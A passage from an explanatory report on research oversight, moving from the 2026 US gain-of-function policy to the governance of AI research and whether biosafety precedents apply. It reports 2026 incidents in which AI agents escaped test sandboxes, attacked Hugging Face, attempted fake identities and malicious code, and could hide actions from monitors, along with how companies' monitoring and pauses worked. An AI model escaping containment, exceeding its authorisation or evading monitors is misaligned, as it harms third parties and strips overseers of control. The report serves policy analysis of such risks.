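Institutions risk being sued as well as losing grants for up to five years. Every grant must state that compliance affects the government's decision to pay, which could expose institutions under the False Claims Act, according to a legal analysis in Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. That law lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained its money with a false statement, and lets whistleblowers bring the case and share the proceeds. Universities therefore have a strong motive to report doubtful cases, and perhaps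 an equally strong one to discourage their staff from studying pathogens at all.

### When it takes effect

News reports gave mid-November 2026 as the start, but the policy has no single starting date. It sets several deadlines:

| Deadline, counted from 20 July 2026 | What is due |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | The federal review body |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies' guidance for institutions; a list of foreign entities of concern |
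| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutions' own committees and training; new terms in grants and contracts; departments' guidance |

In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) counts the first two periods from the day of release, which moves them eight days later.

For researchers, the missing guidance matters more than any of these dates. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps all the projects it has flagged since 2025 on hold until the agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. Only then can projects in the reviewable category apply to restart. The ban is already in effect, so any delay in meeting these conditions prolongs the suspension of work that the government may eventually decide is acceptable.

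Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, still advised researchers to watch for the guidance. NIH's own deadline was a day later, so the guidance was not yet late, but NIH had left institutions almost no time to ask questions.

### Overdue or too broad?

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) praised the policy's "independent, top-down assessments". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports three principles he gave in a newspaper article: some research is too risky to do, everyone in biomedicine must watch for risks, and those who fail to report them will be held accountable. Supporters see the policy as a break with a system in which scientists and their funders judged their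 own projects.

The change is smaller than it sounds. The researcher still makes the first judgement, and if they wrongly declare a project harmless, it may never reach the federal body. That body may audit up to 25% of such declarations each year, which is an improvement on the 2017 framework, but it doesn't have to audit any. The funding agencies also set it up, and its verdict is only a recommendation. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a bill that a U.S. Senate committee sent to the full Senate that September, would instead create a Life Sciences Research Security Board by law, with authority to approve or refuse federal funding.

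Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH policy official, had defended the older rules before a Senate committee. She conceded that officials wrote each policy in response to the most obvious threat at the time, but said that all of them went through years of consultation and that the result was arguably the most rigorous system in the world. The history supports her first point. The advisory board followed the anthrax letters, the suspension followed laboratory mishaps, and the executive order followed a pandemic. Her claim about rigor is harder to judge because the system's reviews are confidential.

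Critics of the new policy mostly accept that dangerous research needs oversight, but they object to how much other research it will stop. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that the broad categories will "impede our ability" to deal with outbreaks. The society's strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), Shahbaz Salehi, who runs infection prevention at a Californian hospital, argues that hospitals depend on knowing how pathogens behave before those pathogens arrive. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the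 policy's wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

None of these critics names a useful project that the policy has ended, though few could have known of one in the first weeks. Drawing on a small set of publications and interviews with eight experts, the auditors found that research of this kind had taught scientists a good deal about how pathogens infect people and spread. They found broad agreement that it carried risks of both accident and misuse, but not that it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

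That suggests a ban limited to experiments like the flu studies of 2011 would do little harm to medicine in the short run. The critics' case is much stronger for routine work on drug resistance and immunity, which laboratories need to do but which resembles the forbidden outcomes on paper. Officials could settle most of this by publishing worked examples of what is banned, what needs review and what can proceed freely. Without them, cautious institutions will interpret the ban as broadly as possible to avoid the five-year penalty.

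The policy does less to address the fear that began this period, that somebody would use published knowledge to make a weapon. It doesn't restrict most purely computational work, including software that designs new organisms, but calls for an interagency group to monitor it. The government is putting more effort into controlling materials. Someone who has designed a pathogen on a computer still needs DNA to build it. By 13 July 2027, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter asking legislators to make screening of online orders mandatory, because AI could help people overcome the lack of knowledge that has kept most of them from making biological weapons.

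## Oversight of AI research so far

The 2003 nanotechnology law mentioned superhuman AI only as a subject for study, and no American agency has to approve an AI experiment before it starts. Most oversight comes from AI researchers, their conferences and universities, and the companies that train the largest models. They have reused methods that biologists and nanotechnologists had already tried, including expert panels, review committees and voluntary pauses. Until recently they were responding to ordinary harms, such as biased data, or to the conjecture that people might lose the ability to direct or stop an AI system. In the summer of 2026, several AI systems got out of their test environments, and two companies stopped part of their own work.

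### The 2009 panel

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In its description of the study, AAAI cited "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" and asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines. Horvitz said the society would have had to make a statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati", according to Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried*.

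Nineteen of the panel's 25 members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, write that they chose the site mainly because it is a very good place for reflection, but also for its association with the 1975 conference. They saw little other resemblance between the meetings, because the biologists had met during a pause to deal with a new technique, whereas AI had progressed steadily, at a pace some of its own researchers found disappointing.

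The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which then do the same. It also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. One of its groups suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. Yet some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better, and the chairs expected such work to clarify how likely one was. It was odd to propose reassuring the public while also asking for research into how large the risk was.

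The panel's verdict was a judgement about the state of the field, like the British academies' 2004 judgement about self-replicating machines, and could go out of date in the same way. Unlike the physicists who worked on the ignition of the atmosphere, the panel offered no calculation or natural precedent. The chairs described its members as leading AI researchers, so the panel also shared the collider reviews' weakness of having people judge the safety of their own field.

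Another group considered the risk that criminals and hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learns about its targets and acts in secret. The members knew of no such case, but they recommended work on computer security before one occurred. This was probably the panel's most useful advice, since better security helps whether an attack comes from a person or from a machine that has escaped its test environment.

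The panel could not stop any research and did not try to. AAAI had asked it to consider when major advances might come and whether research guidelines would be valuable, but the chairs' report contains no dates or guidelines.

### Twenty-three principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, brought AI researchers and others to Asilomar for another conference. The institute had surveyed the participants and drafted principles from their answers. It kept only those that 90% of the scientists accepted, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*.

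The result was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Five of the 23 principles cover the conduct of research, 13 cover ethics and values, and five cover the longer term. Principle 22, on the runaway hazard, calls for "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth in their quality or number. Under Principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety while racing one another.

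Principle 22 reflects more concern about the danger than the 2009 panel expressed, but it does not specify which experiments need controls, what counts as strict, or who should check. NIH's 1976 rules were far more specific, and even limited how many bacteria could keep their foreign DNA. The 90% threshold helps explain the difference, because a researcher who would have opposed any particular restriction could still agree that controls should be strict. More than 5,000 people have signed the principles, but signing does not oblige them to submit anything for review.

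The Future of Life Institute was much more specific in March 2023. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Like the Berg letter of 1974, it named the work that should stop, but most of the people who signed it, unlike Berg's group, were not doing that work themselves. It collected more than 31,000 signatures, but OpenAI did not pause any development over safety until 2026.

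### Ethics review at conferences

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, which gives the organisers some influence over it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, a 2021 analysis of the requirement, notes that the organisers gave authors little official guidance on what to write.

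*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors in effect opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable", which the rules allowed if a paper had no foreseeable application. The opt-out rate was 25% for papers on theory and 1% for those on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. Its length suggests that some authors took the task seriously when they expected their work to matter.

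Authors had little reason to be frank, since a reviewer who reads about a serious harm may think less of the paper. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a similar problem with grant applications, where funders tend to ask about public benefit and applicants gain little by volunteering the risks. After one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether the authors have discussed negative effects on society.

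The ethics referrals lasted longer, and other conferences adopted them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested whether they change research. They used ICLR, a large conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for papers it turns down. Reviewers there flagged 107 papers for ethics review in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew a great deal in that time. The researchers took the flagged papers that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, looked for later versions elsewhere, and compared the parts that had caused concern. They found 446 later versions:

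| What the authors changed | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 |
| Mainly the wording, such as the discussion of harms | 153 |
| Methods, procedures such as consent or data access, or both | 76 |

In 83% of cases, the research itself stayed the same. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version, so reviewers at the next conference might never learn that anyone had objected.

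These figures may understate the effect of the flags, because the study could not count authors who abandoned a project after a flag, and it left out papers that ICLR accepted. They may also overstate it, since some of the 76 might have changed anyway. A larger problem is that by the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected the data and run the experiments, as had happened with the mousepox and bird flu papers. Nishi and colleagues suggest an ethics check before the full paper and requiring authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

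### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which tries to reach researchers earlier, began in response to a gap in the older system. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that the philosopher Debra Satz sent an email about a failed grant application and pointed out that ordinary review boards ignore risks to society. Stanford's boards also never saw most AI research, because it has no human subjects.

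The two of them and several colleagues persuaded the university's institute for AI to attach a review to its grants. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process:

1. Applicants write a statement of the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the design of the research will reduce them.
2. The institute judges the scientific merit of the proposals and passes on only those it wants to fund.
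3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from another discipline. They score their concern from 1 to 5.
4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond or make changes.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which has the final say and releases no money until the review is over.

Step 1 originally asked only for risks. Applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began also asking what applicants would do about it.

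One project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools might replace teachers with tutors trained on the teachers' own data. It also asked whether the tutors would learn to neglect struggling students, since a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled may do best by concentrating on those who are easy to keep. The researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with different groups of students and consult experts on fairness in education.

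The panel got less from a project on sensors that detect stress at work. The applicants had raised the danger that repressive governments or oppressive employers might use the sensors for surveillance, but had named no specific safeguards. The panel asked which design features would address that danger. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but had no plan for what might happen once a company sold the device. They eventually promised to describe the device's privacy features in every paper they published, and the panel accepted that.

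In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on all six of the large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported all 41. The medical boards that Stark observed also approved most studies after changes, so a low rejection rate is normal for this kind of committee. But because the panel supported every proposal, nobody has seen what it would do with a project it could not fix.

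Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports a survey of the small-grant holders. All who answered were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. A third of the projects did not reply, nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The changes to the tutoring project are better evidence than the percentages, because they show what the panel asked for and how the project changed in response.

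*Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (Waeiss, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by November 2024 the review had been a condition of the institute's grants for five years. The panel has mostly raised concerns about minority groups, unrepresentative data, misuse, and who gets a say in the research. The review covers only researchers who seek the institute's funding, so it does not reach a company that pays for its own training runs. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to something else their researchers compete for, such as permission to hire. For large AI models, tying the review to computing time might work better.

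### July 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, such as running programs or searching the web. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI (2026) later described the unreleased model involved as an internal research prototype that it had never planned to sell. The company shut the model down and restricted access to it. Because the harm came from the research, a regulator that inspects only finished products would have had nothing to inspect.

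Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in their own tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security testing. In some, a model tried to create fake identities online or slip malicious code into a public software project.

The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale. The July attack was serious but limited, so it does not refute that judgement, and it is not an example of a runaway hazard. But some loss of control has now been observed, so people who want oversight of AI research no longer have to rely entirely on imagined accidents, the way the biologists of 1974 did.

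### The pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. The pause was therefore partly a response to the attack and partly a precaution. It was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

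OpenAI also changed its procedures, and monitors now aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. If the problem is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The company was also rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that writes its own rules can strengthen or weaken them within weeks.

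Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company said on 31 August that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability. It had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

OpenAI had to stop again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, the company had teams of agents try to break out. They found previously unknown flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet", according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it fixed these flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from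 its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit may still exist, and more capable agents will find them easier to use.

On 23 October, the public learned that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, had reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

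These pauses were weaker than the one in 1974. Berg's group asked everyone in the field to stop before anything had gone wrong, and waited for an international meeting of scientists. In 2026 each company stopped after an incident and decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, while its competitors could carry on. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to the technology site tbreak. That is a little harsh, because delaying a large training run is expensive. But outsiders had no independent way to judge whether two weeks, or 11 days, was long enough.

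### Letting outsiders in

After the July attack, employees of AI companies and other safety experts signed a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called for countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for this kind of coordination, according to Fortune. The letter is not binding, but some of its signers would see their own work slow down, unlike most signers of the 2023 letter.

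Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

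METR had already tried something similar. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control at each company as a whole, instead of testing one model at a time. That matters because a model can be dangerous inside a company long before anyone releases it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The pilot, which ended four months before the attack on Hugging Face, was a serious attempt to look for this kind of danger in advance, but METR could only report what it found.

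On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

| | Who decides what happens | What outsiders get to see | Does it bind? | What it responds to |
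|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | The company | The company's own account, sometimes weeks later | No | Real incidents and, at OpenAI, a model's suspected abilities |
| METR's pilot | The company, after METR reports | Internal models and their reasoning | No | A conjectured danger |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | Work in progress | Only as a public promise | Fast progress, soon after real incidents |
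| White House accord | The company and its board | Whatever the auditor can examine | No | Mainly future systems, soon after real incidents |

It is still unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has installed the evaluators. Their usefulness will depend partly on whether they can publish findings the company dislikes and whether anyone has to stop work when they object. METR's pilot is encouraging on the first point, because METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in its report, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions.

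A state can compel unwilling companies to take part in oversight. Legislators had taken up loss of control on the basis of conjecture, before the July attack. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill in the US Senate. Two later state measures concern auditing. Illinois's SB 315 concerns outside audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 concerns a public registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a company or a court identify qualified auditors, but it makes little difference to a laboratory unless another rule requires an audit.

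## Does the reasoning carry over to AI research?

People who want oversight of AI research often appeal to this history. Set out as an argument, the appeal runs roughly like this:

1. Fears about earlier technologies led to oversight, and the oversight let research go on safely.
2. AI research resembles the earlier research in the respects that made the oversight work.
3. So similar oversight should work for AI research.

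Recombinant DNA is the usual example, but it casts doubt on the first premise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, noticed that people cite Asilomar as a success and, according to its *New Report* (2015), wanted to check whether the story was true. Grace (2015) concluded in *The Asilomar Conference* that the dangers were probably "close to non-existent". Research continued safely, but most of it would have been safe without the rules.

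Grace also considered how much the precautions would have helped against a real danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures would prevent half the harm if each escape gave people a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. Imperfect containment therefore helps a great deal with limited accidents and hardly at all with a runaway hazard, so how much the first premise matters for AI depends on which of these people fear.

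The second premise combines six claims, some more plausible than others: that the danger can stay in one place, that few groups do the work, that a public funder can withhold money, that experiments can show whether the fear is justified, that competitors will accept delay, and that insiders can judge fairly.

### Keeping the danger in one place

NIH's rules relied on walls, airlocks and weakened bacteria, but an AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and finds that governments control physical things much better than software or knowledge. Vermeer presents encryption as a warning. For about two decades, the United States classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export.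 Determined foreign users obtained strong encryption anyway, and American companies probably lost sales. The weak "export-grade" versions left security holes, and in 2023 researchers found one in a radio standard that emergency services use.

Containment also makes sense only if the dangerous thing is meant to stay inside, but companies train AI models for other people to use. Biologists have the same difficulty with engineered organisms meant for release into the environment, such as bacteria that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, which describes one theme of the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, says that the 1975 outlook equated physical containment with safety, and that this approach no longer necessarily works for such organisms.

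The best reply is that training a large model takes many specialised chips, which are physical objects. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals to control these chips much as governments control uranium, taking advantage of the small number of suppliers. A model in training also sits in known buildings that somebody could inspect. Containment is therefore a reasonable aim for training and internal testing, though the escapes of 2026 show that companies have not yet mastered it. It fails once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because nobody can recall every copy.

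### Few laboratories and one paymaster

The biologists of 1974 mostly knew one another. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that the field's small size made agreement easier, and that competition and commercial pressure would make it harder today. AI is a much larger field, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and four of them let METR examine theirs in early 2026. If only the largest training runs were restricted, the number of parties who would have to agree may be as manageable as it was for Berg.

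The ability to build dangerous AI may not stay limited to a few. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that joining DNA had become so easy that good high schools were teaching it. That spread did little harm, mainly because joining DNA turned out to be fairly safe. If the ability to build dangerous AI spreads in the same way, the DNA history gives no reason to expect so little harm. Vermeer warns that controls on hardware may stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

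The claim about a public funder is the weakest of the six. NIH could withhold grants, but a company that pays for its own training has no grant to lose. In the analogy's favor, biotechnology companies followed NIH's rules even though they were not bound by them. David Baltimore told Grace that everyone in the industry obeyed every recommendation the RAC made, and she thinks companies were stricter about it than most universities. But NIH was steadily relaxing its rules, while AI companies would have to keep obeying rules that probably needed to become stricter as their models improved. Paul Berg advised Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved, but it is too late to do that for AI.

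Governments could also use liability law. Some proposals in Hatz's review would copy the rules for nuclear plants, which make the operator responsible for accidents, often up to a fixed limit, and require insurance or a government guarantee. An insurer would then have a reason to inspect a company's safeguards before a training run began, as NIH's reviewers did before a grant was awarded. This could work for harms that money can compensate, but no insurer could pay for a runaway hazard.

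### Testing the fear

Biologists reduced their fears partly by experiment. They fed mice bacteria that carried a tumour virus, and the mice did not catch the virus. The result remained informative because the laboratory strain changed little from year to year. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Unlike a bacterium, a model might also behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

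These are serious limits, but AI researchers have some advantages that bacteriologists lacked. They can make exact copies of a model, put each copy through the same situation, and read the reasoning it writes down. They might also use a stand-in, as the virologists did with their mouse virus, by testing a weaker model on a sealed network with fake targets. Such tests are better at confirming a fear than at removing it, because one escape is enough to prove that a model can escape, but a better model might succeed even if the tested one failed a thousand times.

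Grace looked for something measurable that closely tracks the danger, as carbon dioxide in the air tracks the risk of extreme climate change. With such a measure, people can learn before a disaster whether their precautions work. She found no strong example for recombinant DNA or AI. The UK's AI Security Institute now counts unauthorised actions in security tests, and such counts might become a measure of this kind, though it is hard to know how they relate to the chance of a catastrophe.

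### Waiting for competitors

Everyone in the 1974 pause stopped at about the same time, for seven months. When the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in 2023, they "promptly ignored" the request, in Vermeer's words, and so did many of the people who had signed it. Vermeer thought a pause would probably fail without agreement about the risk, but an incident that made the public starkly aware of the risk might change this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of his suggestion. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work for a while, but there was no industry-wide pause. The companies responsible for the incidents apparently responded more strongly than their competitors did.

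A pause can even encourage a rival. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Some refused because they wanted credit for their discoveries, so he proposed that journals register papers on arrival and print them later. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser write in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed papers on fission disappearing from *Physical Review*. They concluded that a bomb must be a real possibility and pressed Moscow harder to take it seriously.

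Governments are reluctant to slow their own companies for the same reason. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, it is not worth giving up safety permanently to gain one.

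That argument is a good reply to a government that wants to abolish its rules, but it is much less reassuring to a laboratory considering a pause. If rivals catch up within months, a six-month pause could erase the laboratory's whole lead, and somebody else would soon build the system it had declined to build. Abiri's figures support rules that apply to everyone, but they give little support to restraint by one company or country.

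Common rules also have to look fair to whoever is behind. According to a study Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like a way to preserve the American lead. According to the same study, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Berg had a far easier job, since Cohen and Boyer, who were ahead, signed his letter and were giving up only a few months.

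### Insiders as judges

Grace found that Berg, James Watson and Maxine Singer had all noticed that their colleagues thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Robert Pollack, whose telephone call to Berg began the controversy, said he would probably have explained the danger away if the experiment had been his, and described a "shade" that comes over a person's eyes. If the scientists had simply known their own work well enough to see that it was safe, an hour's conversation should have been enough to convince their colleagues.

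Financial interests make fair judgement harder. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a meeting that Alexander Capron organised 25 years after the original Asilomar conference to consider whether it was still a good model. The participants, including many of the original organisers, agreed that it was not, partly because powerful commercial interests had given genetic scientists conflicts of interest. Blue and Hogan have a similar complaint about the 2017 AI principles, which came out of an invitation-only conference and, in their view, helped the industry control how governments would oversee it.

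The case for insiders is that only they knew what the experiments involved, so nobody else would have raised the alarm in 1971 or 1973. Berg and Baltimore also told Grace that the Asilomar meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They are probably right that specialists have to estimate the danger, but that doesn't qualify specialists to decide how much danger other people should accept.

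Berg and the others noticed that researchers judged rivals' experiments more harshly than their own. If AI researchers do the same, rival laboratories might make good critics of each other's riskiest training runs. But they would also have a commercial motive to delay one another, or might agree to be lenient with each other, so someone outside the industry would have to decide whether a run goes ahead.

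### A training run under the 1976 rules

Suppose a company wants to train its largest model yet and has to follow the steps that NIH set for a biologist looking for a chicken gene.

| Step in 1976 | Counterpart for a training run |
|---|---|
| Show that conventional methods would not give the same knowledge | Possible: show that a smaller model would not do |
| Check the list of prohibited experiments | Only whatever the company's own rules prohibit |
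| Look up the hazard from the source of the DNA | Weak: the company knows the size of the run beforehand, but not what the model will be able to do |
| Work in a laboratory of the right level, P1 to P4 | Good in principle: isolated networks and restricted access |
| Use a weakened host that can barely survive outside | Almost none |
| Have a local committee certify the laboratory and NIH judge the hazard | Half: the company's staff can review the run, but no American agency has to approve it |
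| Lower the containment after learning more | Good: test the model and relax the restrictions if it passes |
| Keep the organism out of the environment | Partial: keep the weights private and sell access |
| Lose the grant for breaking the rules | None if the company pays for the run itself |

The hazard table is hard to adapt to AI research. The biologist knew before she started that her DNA came from a chicken, and that did not change during the experiment. The company can measure the computing power it will use, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models, but it discovers particular abilities only during training or afterwards. OpenAI, for example, was still developing Astra when it found preliminary evidence of a critical level of hacking ability. A sensible adaptation would be to classify the run again at fixed points and stop it if the model's abilities exceeded what its containment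 could handle.

AI research has no good equivalent of the weakened host. The strain χ1776 died without nutrients it could get only in a laboratory. A very large model needs more computing power than most people own, which limits where it can run, but this protection weakens as computers get cheaper. It would also be very hard to prove that a model met a limit like EK2's one in 100 million.

By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, meeting that limit takes 300 million trials without a failure. A bacteriologist can test that many bacteria in about a third of a millilitre of dense culture. If a company ran a thousand ten-minute tests of an AI agent at a time, 300 million tests would take nearly six years, and the model would be long out of date by then. Developers would have to settle for a much weaker guarantee or understand the model's internals well enough to need fewer trials.

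A ban on deliberate release like NIH's would not necessarily put an AI company out of business. Eli Lilly sold insulin made by Genentech's engineered bacteria without selling the bacteria, and an AI company can sell its model's answers without releasing the weights. Publishing the weights would be equivalent to releasing the organism. The comparison is weaker for agents because, unlike insulin, they act on the outside world on a customer's instructions. A better guide for agents is the RAC's abandoned draft, which would have allowed releases after sufficiently convincing tests.

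Congress could close some of the gaps in the table by creating an outside reviewer and a penalty for breaking the rules. Nobody yet knows how to make a reliable hazard table or a model that stops working outside the laboratory, so legislation can't close those gaps.

### Grey goo and the case for a discount

A sceptic can use the same history to argue that warnings about AI should be given less weight, because experts once warned of grey goo and it never came.

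Nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine, so the absence of a grey goo disaster is no evidence about how dangerous such machines would be. Molecular assemblers did not arrive when Bill Joy expected them, which is some evidence that forecasts of when a technology will arrive are unreliable. It is therefore reasonable to discount predictions of when much more powerful AI will arrive, but this has little bearing on AI systems that already exist.

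The discount argument also treats every disaster that failed to happen as a false alarm, when the reasons can be very different:

| What became of the fear | Examples |
|---|---|
| Evidence showed that it was mistaken | A nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere; an epidemic of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* |
| Precautions prevented the harm | Probably some escapes of dangerous pathogens |
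| Nobody has tested it | Grey goo; mirror life |
| It came true | A death from laboratory smallpox in 1978; babies with edited genomes in 2018 |

Only fears of the first kind justify a discount. Cases in which a precaution averted the feared harm are the hardest to identify, because the harm is also absent when the precaution was needless. Telling the two apart would require comparing similar laboratories with and without the precaution. Pathogen containment is the most plausible example of a precaution that worked, since Janet Parker's death in Birmingham showed that a virus can escape a laboratory and kill someone. Sealed laboratories have very likely prevented other such deaths, but nobody can say how many.

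The count depends heavily on how past fears are classified. Imagine ten fears, of which four were mistaken, two were about real dangers that were averted, three are untested and one came true. The sceptic observes that nine of the ten disasters never happened, which makes fear look wrong 90% of the time. If we leave out the three untested fears, three of the remaining seven, or 43%, were about real dangers. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but the same history can clearly support either a large discount or a fairly small one.

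The choice of cases adds a further bias. Grey goo is famous because it was so lurid. The worry that nanoparticles might be toxic led to ordinary laboratory work, and hardly anyone remembers it as a scare. Harms that almost nobody foresaw, such as the birth defects from thalidomide, are missing because there was no early fear to count. The list also can't include a fear of human extinction that came true, because nobody would have survived to record it.

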